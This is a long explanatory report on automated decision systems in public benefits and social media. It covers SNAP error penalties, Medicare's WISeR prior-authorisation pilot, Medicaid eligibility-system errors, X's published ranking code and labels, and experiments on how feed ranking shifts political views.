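Suppose ten families are each entitled to $300 a month. A state pays eight of them correctly, but gives one $400 and another $200. The two mistakes cancel out in the budget, but the error rate counts both. The errors total $200 out of $3,000, or 6.7%, which is above the threshold.

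The state could bring its error rate down to zero by calculating the two families' benefits more carefully, or by demanding more payslips than they can supply and then cutting them off. The second method would leave two eligible families with nothing. The federal government measures wrongful refusals separately, so they don't raise the rate that determines the penalty. A state that has to pay 15% of benefits would also save $45 a month for each family it dropped.

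Even if no official intends it, a model trained to find errors will probably flag families with irregular hours or several part-time jobs most, because they are the hardest to pay correctly. Each flag may lead to a request for another document, and some people will miss the deadline. Vollers reports in *Red states target SNAP fraud, errors under threat of costly federal penalties* that Republican state proposals mostly involve checking households' eligibility more often. She reports that monthly checks might add to agencies' workload without reducing errors, especially if states don't pay for more staff. Alaska blames its own errors on complex rules, manual processes and staffing problems.

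States still have good reasons to check. Recipients have to repay overpayments, usually through smaller benefits in later months, so a caseworker who catches an error before payment can spare a family a debt. Underpayments also count towards the error rate, so states have a reason to find people who are getting too little. A state that cannot afford its share might cut food aid much more severely. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* warns that some states could leave the programme altogether.

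The AI checks could help or harm eligible families, and the error rate alone isn't enough to tell which. A state would also need to report how many flagged families lost their benefits and how many of those families were eligible.

### Asking permission in Medicare

State agencies run the SNAP checks themselves and pay vendors for software. In Medicare, the federal health insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, the government has handed the checking to private companies. Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to ask for approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began requiring this for some treatments in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction).

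According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the pilot will run through 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS assigned one company to each state, so a doctor who distrusts that company cannot use another.

The pilot started with 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, implants that stimulate nerves, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes. It excludes emergencies and anything that would be dangerous to delay. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on these treatments in 2024, and their average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. The health research group KFF calculated these figures, which appear in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. They are a strong reason to scrutinise skin substitutes,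 but a much weaker reason to make patients wait for a steroid injection.

Doctors can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays. If payment is refused after treatment, the patient or the doctor may have to cover the cost.

The companies use AI to compare a patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. Jeremy Friese, the founder of Humata Health, which handles Oklahoma, told Bloomberg Government that the company's computers can approve care but never refuse it (*Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*). CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. The software still influences which patients have to wait for a clinician, and if it also shows the clinician a recommendation, the safeguard could be weaker because people tend to follow such advice.

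### Paid by the refusal

The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves and nothing for approving a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that CMS calculates the payment for each refused request by taking the average cost of that treatment in the region, then applying a discount, the company's payment rate and an adjustment for quality.

The document does not give the payment rate, and critics cite different figures. In an early statement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records, put the rate at up to 20% of the savings. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a post in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, puts it at up to 25%. The post also quotes a warning from CMS's actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

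CMS has tried to counter that incentive. A company is not paid for a refusal that a doctor overturns by resubmitting the request or appealing. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company pays for every extra review but can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment. CMS also audits decisions and can cut payments or remove a company from the pilot. But according to records that EFF obtained and released in September 2026, a low quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10%.

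If a treatment costs $5,000 and the company's share is 20% with no discount, each refusal earns it $1,000. A company that correctly refuses 200 requests earns $200,000. If it wrongly refuses another 50 and every doctor resubmits successfully, it earns nothing extra and has to pay for the second reviews. If all 50 doctors give up, it earns a total of $250,000, or $225,000 after a 10% quality deduction. The rules therefore discourage wrongful refusals that someone is likely to contest, but uncontested ones remain profitable. An audit strict enough to end the contract would change that incentive.

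Appealing is also difficult. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), doctors can appeal only after they have provided the treatment and submitted a claim, so someone has to risk paying for it. A patient who cannot take that risk can only ask the same company again. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many appeals succeed.

### What happened in the first months

Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF's records. Virtix Health, which handles requests in Washington, refused more than it approved. In Texas, officials and company staff estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

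These figures do not show that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose treatments it believed doctors overuse, and a first refusal may only mean that a document was missing. A blind second review of a random sample of refusals would help determine whether they were wrong.

The evidence of delay is clearer. CMS told the companies to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Citizens' Council for Health Freedom's *WISeR Introduces Prior Authorization Requirements into Traditional Medicare* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell presented data from 16 hospitals in Washington state, where approvals that used to take one to three days were taking 15 to 20. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. CMS ordered Virtix, one of the companies, to submit a plan to fix its missed deadlines. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of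 AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) calls the order an early test of the agency's ability to oversee such companies.

Much of this trouble came from a rushed launch, not from bad judgements by AI. CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. Medicare's computers can take 24 to 36 hours just to create the tracking number that each request needs.

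Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University found that use of the listed treatments fell by about 20% in the pilot's six states compared with the rest of the country, and that steroid injections for pain fell by about 15% between January and June. Use of treatments that needed no approval did not change significantly, so the approval rule probably caused the fall. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers could not tell whether patients had lost wasteful treatment or treatment they needed. Medicare would save the same amount in either case, and the company would earn the same share of the savings.

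CMS argues that traditional Medicare also has a bad incentive, because paying doctors for each treatment rewards unnecessary ones. It points out that unneeded procedures expose patients to costs and infections, and that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, conceded that there were "probably kinks" but defended the pilot. CMS is right that paying for each treatment rewards unnecessary ones, but paying reviewers for refusals adds an opposite bias, and there is no reason to expect the two to balance for each patient. A flat fee for every decision would remove the incentive to refuse, though it would reward speed over careful review unless CMS audited the results.

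The pilot's legal footing is also in doubt. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that officials had not followed proper procedure in setting it up, according to an article excerpted on Drudge Retort. The finding does not address whether the pilot's decisions are accurate, and CMS has continued the pilot. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, for which a wait of several weeks would be far more dangerous.

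### Depending on a contractor without AI

Patients may not know whose software is involved in reviewing their treatment. In Arizona, they deal with Zyter, a company that uses software infrastructure from the data company Palantir, according to Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program*, which draws on the EFF records.

Much older kinds of software create the same dependence. States use eligibility systems to decide who gets Medicaid, the public health insurance for people who are poor or disabled. These systems typically apply written rules, such as approving anyone whose income and disability status meet set conditions, rather than learning from past cases or estimating anyone's risk. Yet Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, describe a history of errors in systems run by the consulting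 firm Deloitte.

Marie Noon, of Brighton, Michigan, was eligible for Medicaid in 2025, but the state refused her because of an error in its benefits system. She disputed the decision for months before the state reversed it. Noon is a former bank manager who is comfortable with technology, but she still wanted to give up several times.

The 2025 law is now adding to the strain because states must build its new requirements into these systems. A state that has relied on one firm's software for years may find it hard to switch, because the replacement would have to take over every open case without interrupting anyone's coverage. A mistake like the one in Noon's case is easier to prove when a system follows written rules than when it uses a learned model, but Noon still needed months to get it corrected.

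## How X decides which posts are seen

Marie Noon knew that Michigan had refused her, so she could dispute the decision. But when a post does badly on X, the social network that Elon Musk bought as Twitter in 2022, its author usually hears nothing. The post stays on their profile, where anyone can open it, but it may reach almost nobody. This is because X's default feed, For You, shows each user a selection of posts in an order that software calculates for that user.

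The average user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Only posts that X ranks near the top for a user have much chance of being seen.

### From millions of posts to one feed

On 13 August 2026, X published much of the code behind this feed, including the numbers it uses to rank posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the system works.

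X builds a new feed each time a user requests one. A component called Thunder collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, search for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and Phoenix cuts millions of candidates down to a small set. In the version X published in January, Phoenix inferred a user's interests from the last 128 posts they had engaged with. The software then removes duplicates and any post that is more than 48 hours old, already seen by the user, or from an account the user has blocked or muted.

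For each remaining post, Phoenix estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, report it to moderators and so on. dicemanorama (2026), an online guide to the code X published in May, counts 19 such predictions per post. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The table gives the main weights from August.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
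| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Business Today agrees on most of these but puts a follow at 8.

Suppose Phoenix gives a reader a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Leaving out all other reactions, the score is

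0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 − 0.0001 × 234 ≈ 0.127.

If the predicted chance of a report rises to 0.1%, the score becomes

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 − 0.001 × 234 = −0.084.

The reader is as likely as before to like or reply to the post, and the chance that they would report it is only 1 in 1,000. But the post now ranks below every post with a positive score.

X's weights apply to the predicted chances that a post will be liked or reported, not to the number of likes or reports it has received. After the release, some people concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5), and X added a note the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so for a post with average chances, the predicted chance of a report subtracts less than half of what the predicted chance of a like adds.

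X also says that a group cannot easily bury a post by reporting it together. A report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reported the post, and it counts towards ranking only if that person saw the post in their home feed. People who follow a link from a hostile group chat to report a post should therefore have little effect on its ranking.

X adjusts the scores before it shows the feed. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 for readers who do not follow its author, so the post that scored 0.127 drops to 0.095. If several posts by one author are candidates for the feed, X reduces the score of each one after the first, by up to three-quarters. It also moves some new posts by accounts with few followers up to about 15th or 16th place, which gives them a chance to find an audience. Finally, it separates similar posts.

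### Labels that keep a post from strangers

A low score makes a post less likely to appear, but a visibility label can keep it out of strangers' feeds whatever its score. X has labels for spam, harmful links, sexual content, violent images, abuse and impersonation, among other things. Under some labels, followers can still see the post, but X stops recommending it to anyone else. The author may then get the usual replies from regular readers but stop reaching new readers. Users call this hidden reduction of reach shadowbanning.

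Some labels are more restrictive. A label for breaches of X's civic integrity rules can confine a post to its author's page. Another, named "for emergency use only", puts the post behind a warning and removes it from the home feed.

Clayton Bax read the part of the August code that looks for coordinated spam in replies and described it in *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), on his blog Onyx Digital Intelligence. A language model reads a thread and lists the replies that look like spam. Fixed rules then discard the result if the model has flagged only one post, if the newest reply is not on the list, or if the person who started the thread has already answered that account. Otherwise, X sets the reply's ranking score to zero and adds a label. These checks should prevent some false accusations, though X has not published how many remain.

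The same code ignores replies in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, presumably because few people would see the spam. It also does not apply the label to government accounts or to accounts that X gives a high internal reputation score.

That exemption can hide a demotion. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026), Bax shows that the software can skip the label for an exempt account and still set the score of that account's reply to zero. The author would lose reach without seeing a label. Bax read one version of the code and does not know how often this happens. It would affect officials and prominent accounts more than ordinary users, but it means that X may have demoted a post even if the post has no label.

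### One edit changes everyone's reach

X has kept adjusting the weights. By early December it had changed the weight for "not interested" four times, from −43.2 to −55.72, and raised the weight for a like from 0.5 to 0.708.

X's penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew between August and December, but it weakened relative to likes. One predicted "not interested" offset about 86 equally likely likes in August and about 79 in December. The penalty strengthened relative to copying a link, whose weight stayed at 20. Together, these changes helped posts that people like and hurt posts that people mainly pass on by link.

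An engineer at X can change the ranking of every account's posts by editing one number, and the people who wrote the posts would notice only that their view counts had gone up or down. These particular changes look like routine tuning. Platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted when Twitter first published its ranking formula in 2023.

The December code also contains a rule that X has not switched on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than seven reposts for every 100 likes, a pattern X calls "negativity". A flood warning could easily fit that pattern, because people repost it without liking it.

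X can also change people's reach without changing the published weights, because a retrained model can favour different authors. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that Musk announced two new models, one that better predicts how long a user will look at a post and one that searches for posts people read to the end. X has not disclosed how much these predictions count compared with likes and replies.

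### What the published code can and cannot show

X's earlier releases left out much more. In 2023 the company published code without key parameters or trained models, according to CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics. A note with the code did give some weights, which made a reply equal to 27 reposts. In August 2026 a reply was equal to five reposts.

Musk promised to keep the 2023 code current, but X let it go out of date. In January 2026 he promised a new release every four weeks, PPC Land (2026) reports. X kept the weights hidden in that month's release, VentureBeat (2026) found. In May, X (2026) added a version of the system that outsiders could run. The August release was about 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, and X let outside specialists in recommendation systems review it beforehand.

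The August code shows whether X discounts strangers' posts and how much more a reply is worth than a like, so people who post no longer have to guess. Critics can use the published numbers to argue about those choices, and can compare releases to see what X has changed.

Outsiders still cannot work out why a particular post ranked where it did. In the example above, the post's score depended on whether Phoenix estimated the chance of a report at 0.01% or 0.1%, and only X knows which. The company published the code for training Phoenix and a small demonstration model, but not the larger trained model it uses. If that model overestimated how often people report posts in a certain dialect, those posts would lose reach even though the formula looks neutral.

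X also withheld the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. (Grok is the AI model of xAI, X's sister company.) X says publishing them would help spammers and other bad actors get around the rules. As with Britain's benefit-advance model, that reason does not justify keeping error rates secret too. Bax found that the reply-spam code already counts what it detects and what it skips, so X could publish at least those totals.

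Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the published code is what X runs. In November, for example, X added labels for posts that fish for replies. According to its description, predicted replies to such a post no longer count towards the post's score, but the public code lacks the last switch that would put this into effect. Outsiders can make a good guess about whether the switch is on, but they cannot confirm it. Anil Dash, a technology executive, complained to Fortune (2023) that Musk's first release was "necessarily incomplete". The 2026 releases are much more complete, but they still lack some parts, including those that judge what a post says.

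### Whether Musk has raised his own reach

Those gaps matter because people have long suspected Musk of using the feed to promote himself and his politics. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer, citing people inside the company, reported that engineers had boosted his posts by a factor of 1,000 after one of them drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. Musk called reports of a boost false and cited his views and likes over the previous six months as evidence.

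Under the August 2026 formula, a factor of 1,000 would raise the score of 0.127 to 127. A post certain to get every positive reaction Antipov lists would score only about 43. The 2023 formula was different, but a boost of that size would have put Musk near the top of almost any feed he was eligible to appear in.

The code Twitter published that spring sorted authors into groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Musk. According to comments in the code, the groups were "used purely for metrics collection" and helped engineers make sure that changes did not harm one group more than another. Musk said he had not known about them and that the software should not divide people by party. The separate statistics on Musk suggest that engineers were tracking how his posts performed, and they would have needed such figures to notice when his reach fell, though collecting the statistics does not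 raise the rank of his posts.

The evidence from July 2024 is more ambiguous. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, researchers in Australia, analysed public engagement figures from before and after 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president. In a working paper, they found that views of Musk's posts rose by about 138% and reposts by about 238%, and suggested that X might have changed its algorithm. But a gunman had shot at Trump that day, and a surge of interest in Musk's endorsement could also have raised his figures. Comparing him with other prominent users helps only a little, since none of them both owned the platform and had just endorsed a candidate. The researchers would have needed to know how X scored his posts and how often it put them in people's feeds to separate the two explanations.

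*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, by Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, used better data, taken from users' own feeds after Musk bought Twitter but before he renamed it. It found, as earlier studies had, that right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences in algorithmic feeds. Twitter's own researchers had reported in 2021, before Musk bought the company, that its algorithm gave right-leaning politicians more reach in most of the countries they studied, so the newer finding alone does not implicate him. A formula that rewards replies might favour whichever side provokes more argument, even if nobody at the company wants that result.

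There is good reason to think that X's owner, Elon Musk, could raise or lower anyone's reach. According to one serious but disputed report, he raised his own in 2023; the evidence about July 2024 is weaker. Reading the current code would not settle the matter, because a boost need not mention Musk by name. An engineer could exempt certain accounts from a label, or train the model on data that favours them. The question matters because an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, described in Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), suggests that the feed can shift political opinions.

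### What an author can find out and contest

With the August release, X launched Under the Hood, a tool that shows users the labels on their account and posts. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that X wanted users to be able to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach".

The tool began as a pilot for a random group of users and is now open only to accounts more than a year old that posted at least ten times in the previous month. Since 19 September, it has also shown when X restricted a post to comply with a country's laws and named the country, according to Engadget's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026).

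At first, users could see how many of their posts had a label but not which ones. On 30 October X began listing the labelled posts, but only if they made up fewer than 5% of the account's posts in that period, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026). Someone who posted 200 times can therefore see the list if nine posts are labelled, but not if ten are. Someone who posted 20 times or fewer can never see which posts were labelled, because a single post is already at least 5% of the total. The rule withholds the list from the people X has restricted most, who have the strongest reason to want it. It may be meant to stop spammers from testing which of their posts get through. X does not say what it shows users who don't get the list, according to Tesla Mag's *Vos posts X sont-ils bridés ?*.

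A label's name also reveals little about what X objected to. The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, warned in September 2026 in its guide to the tool, *Is your own government censoring you?*, that users with a label had no easy way to tell what they had done wrong. For some replies, X stores the language model's reason for a low score, but Bax found that it keeps only the last 500 characters. If X ever showed that text to the reply's author, it might begin mid-sentence.

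An author who finds a label no longer has to assume that a post did badly because it was dull, and can look for the label's likely cause or complain in public with evidence. Descriptions of the tool mention no way to dispute a label. The tool also doesn't show ranking scores, so an author whose posts have no labels will see no sign of a problem even if Phoenix predicts that people will dislike them. EU law gives users there a right to be told why a platform has restricted a post's visibility, but most users elsewhere have no such right.

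X has invited outsiders to propose changes to its code. Its head of product said that engineers would consider them, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A programmer who found an unfair rule might get it changed for all users, but only if X agreed and the rule was not in the systems X has withheld.

Readers can avoid X's ranking more easily than authors can, by switching to the Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first. This helps an author reach only the followers who switch, and it doesn't help new readers find the author's posts.

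## What feed ranking does to political views

X lets users choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed, so researchers can test how ranking affects people's opinions without the company's help. They can pay some users to stay on one feed and some to stay on the other, then compare their views.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied people who switched to or from X's ranked feed in the summer of 2023. Those who switched to it became somewhat more conservative on current issues, though not more attached to the Republican Party. Those who switched away from it did not change their views.

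### Seven weeks on one feed or the other

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the study. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them $2.50 to use it and return for a final survey. Some people kept their old feed and others had to switch, which produced four groups.

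| Feed before the study | Feed during the study | People | Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

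The policy column shows how much people prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The next column is about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the last is about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

The effect of switching the algorithm on is the difference between the first two rows. It was 4.7 percentage points for policy priorities (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7), 5.5 for the Trump investigations (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 for Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). The effect of switching it off, the difference between the last two rows, was never more than about one point.

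The researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index to guard against chance findings. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle to about 55th place among 100 people ranked from least to most conservative.

Switching the algorithm on had almost no effect (−0.004 standard deviations) on a combined measure of party identification and affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Most of the change in views seems to have been among Republicans and independents, with very little among Democrats, though the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably. Opposition to the Trump investigations rose mainly among his more loyal supporters. So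 the ranked feed probably strengthened or extended views that people already leaned towards, and there is little sign that it converted opponents.

### What the ranked feed showed people

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The researchers used the language model Llama 3 to label each post's political leaning and type of author, and checked its labels against human annotators' labels.

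| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Both feeds contained more liberal than conservative posts, probably because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But the ranked feed increased the conservative share more than the liberal share. For Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4% of political posts to 9.3%.

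The largest change was in news, which fell by more than half. Judith Möller, a communication researcher, considers this particularly problematic because people on the ranked feed also saw fewer posts that journalists had checked (Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*). The experiment cannot show whether the extra conservative posts or the drop in news changed people's views, since everyone who switched got both.

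### Why switching off did not move views back

If leaving the ranked feed had the opposite effect to joining it, people who left should have become about 0.12 standard deviations less conservative. Instead, their conservatism index rose by 0.017. The published significance level implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a fall of 0.12. A lack of data does not explain the difference, because about three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one.

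Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user has chosen. The ranked feed adds posts by strangers, including conservative activists, and the user follows a few of them. If the user then returns to the chronological feed, those activists' posts still appear.

The researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The ranked feed did not increase their following of liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological feed kept following much the same kinds of accounts as those who stayed on the ranked feed.

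The extension also recorded what people would have seen on the feed they were not using. Among people who had switched to the ranked feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher than among those who had never switched (interval 2.6 to 15.5). This is good evidence that using the ranked feed changes what people see after they leave it.

Some of this evidence comes from a small sample. Only 270 of those who switched to the ranked feed shared their accounts, so a difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. Also, no one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had been using it before the study, so the researchers had to compare different people to infer that its effect on opinions lasts.

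Those people had all chosen the chronological feed, since the ranked feed is the default, so they may also differ from other users in ways that affect the results. They were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated, but reweighting the data to remove such differences did not change the results. They may also have cared more about controlling what they saw, or reacted more strongly to unfamiliar posts, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out.

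In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from Gauthier's university, Costa asks what several years on the feed could do if seven weeks can shift opinions. Among the four groups, people who had used the ranked feed all along held much the same views as those who had used it for only seven weeks. This tentatively suggests that the effect does not keep growing, although differences between the groups could hide some growth.

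### The experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Until this study, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms did not affect political views. That evidence came from *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to move consenting users from ranked feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 US election.

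The change greatly reduced the time people spent on both platforms. Guess and colleagues found that people saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, while the amount of uncivil content they saw on Facebook fell. Yet their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, had no effect on attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

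These users already had ranked feeds before the experiment, so Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. Switching it off on X also had no effect, so the two studies agree on the one comparison they share. The Meta result does not rule out that the algorithm had already influenced users before the experiment.

The Facebook experiment also doesn't show that the algorithm had affected users' political views. Facebook users may have followed different kinds of accounts, or Facebook's algorithm may have promoted different posts. Facebook also made temporary emergency changes to its feed after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud, so part of the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the algorithm. A better test would assign new users to one feed or the other when they join, before the algorithm has influenced whom they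 follow. Meta could easily run this test, but outsiders would find it very hard.

Studies in which people leave a platform fit the explanation that the accounts people follow matter. People who leave no longer see those accounts, while people who only switch off the ranking still do. Gauthier and colleagues cite one study in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization, and another in which leaving it before the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the second result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

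### Changing how much hostility people see

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on X in 2024 that changed how people felt about the other party. The researchers wrote a browser extension that reordered the For You feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight attributes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. About a tenth of the posts participants normally saw met that standard.

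In total, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. For the first three days everyone saw their usual feed. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | People in the experiment, including controls | Change in exposure | Change in warmth towards the other party (95% interval) |
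|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American partisan feeling, but that implies a trend of only about 0.7 degrees a year. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. The result is more convincing because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, and short surveys inside the feed found similar effects. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the effect on emotions was no longer significant in the final survey.

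The researchers found no significant change in how often people visited X, liked posts or shared them. A platform could perhaps reduce hostility without losing much activity, although a larger study might detect a small loss. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

This experiment warmed feelings within a week, whereas switching X's algorithm off changed nothing in seven weeks. The extension pushed down hostile posts from any account, but a chronological feed still shows those from accounts the user follows. X can change how often each kind of post appears, so it has more influence over what users see than they have by switching feeds.

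Similar evidence comes from Bluesky, a smaller network that allows custom feeds. Researchers gave about 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users, whose posts engagement ranking tends to amplify. Northwestern University (2026), where the lead researcher works, reports that the engagement feed promoted toxic and divisive political posts, and that the third feed reduced this without making the platform less enjoyable.

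### Why people see posts they object to

Platforms that rank by engagement assume people want more of what they react to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to political opponents, and that users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side.

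For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected both feeds from 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They also asked the users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and pleasure. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to reflect the users' values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

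Epstein and colleagues trace the mismatch to replies. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes. Someone who argues with a politician's post may therefore see more posts by similar politicians.

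The researchers wrote in an article republished by Fast Company Middle East that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. They think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. Epstein told 404 Media that there might also be more right-wing content on X. The researchers only observed what people did, so they cannot prove that replying caused the mismatch. But Democrats may have been arguing with conservative posts, which could be one reason X showed them more of those posts in 2023 without changing their views much.

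Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed in August 2026 that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said this was "no longer true". He said that the month before, X had made predicted replies to friends' posts count 15 times as much, and that this had cut provocative content by about 90%. He published no data, and in the ranking weights X released that month, a predicted reply still counted ten times as much as a like.

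### How far the X results can be trusted

Outside experts who reviewed the 2023 experiment mostly praised its methods but questioned how widely its results apply. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out that the experiment covered only people who already used X often. Participants averaged 50 years old, and 78% were white. Möller would have preferred a representative sample, but notes that the researchers compared people who switched feeds with similar people who did not. The unrepresentative sample therefore casts less doubt on whether the effect is real than on how large it would be among Americans in general.

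Some participants did not use the feed they were assigned. About 85% said they had used it always or most of the time, and the extension recorded 89% on the assigned feed when it checked. The main estimates include people who did not comply, which would usually make the effect look smaller. Estimates for those who complied were similar.

People who had to switch feeds also dropped out slightly more often (22.7% versus 20.9%). Möller calls this difference significant, but its p-value was 0.077, above the usual 0.05 threshold. If those who quit were mainly people the new feed annoyed, the switchers who stayed could be unusually receptive to it. The researchers calculated how much selective dropout could have changed the results and concluded that it did not explain them.

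Participants reported their attitudes in surveys, and nobody recorded how they voted. Möller says that media often affect which issues people consider important, but rarely their deeper values or party loyalties. The results for policy priorities fit that pattern well. An effect on views about the war in Ukraine is more unusual. She thinks researchers would need to check whether X has a similar bias in Germany, where only 5% of people use it for news.

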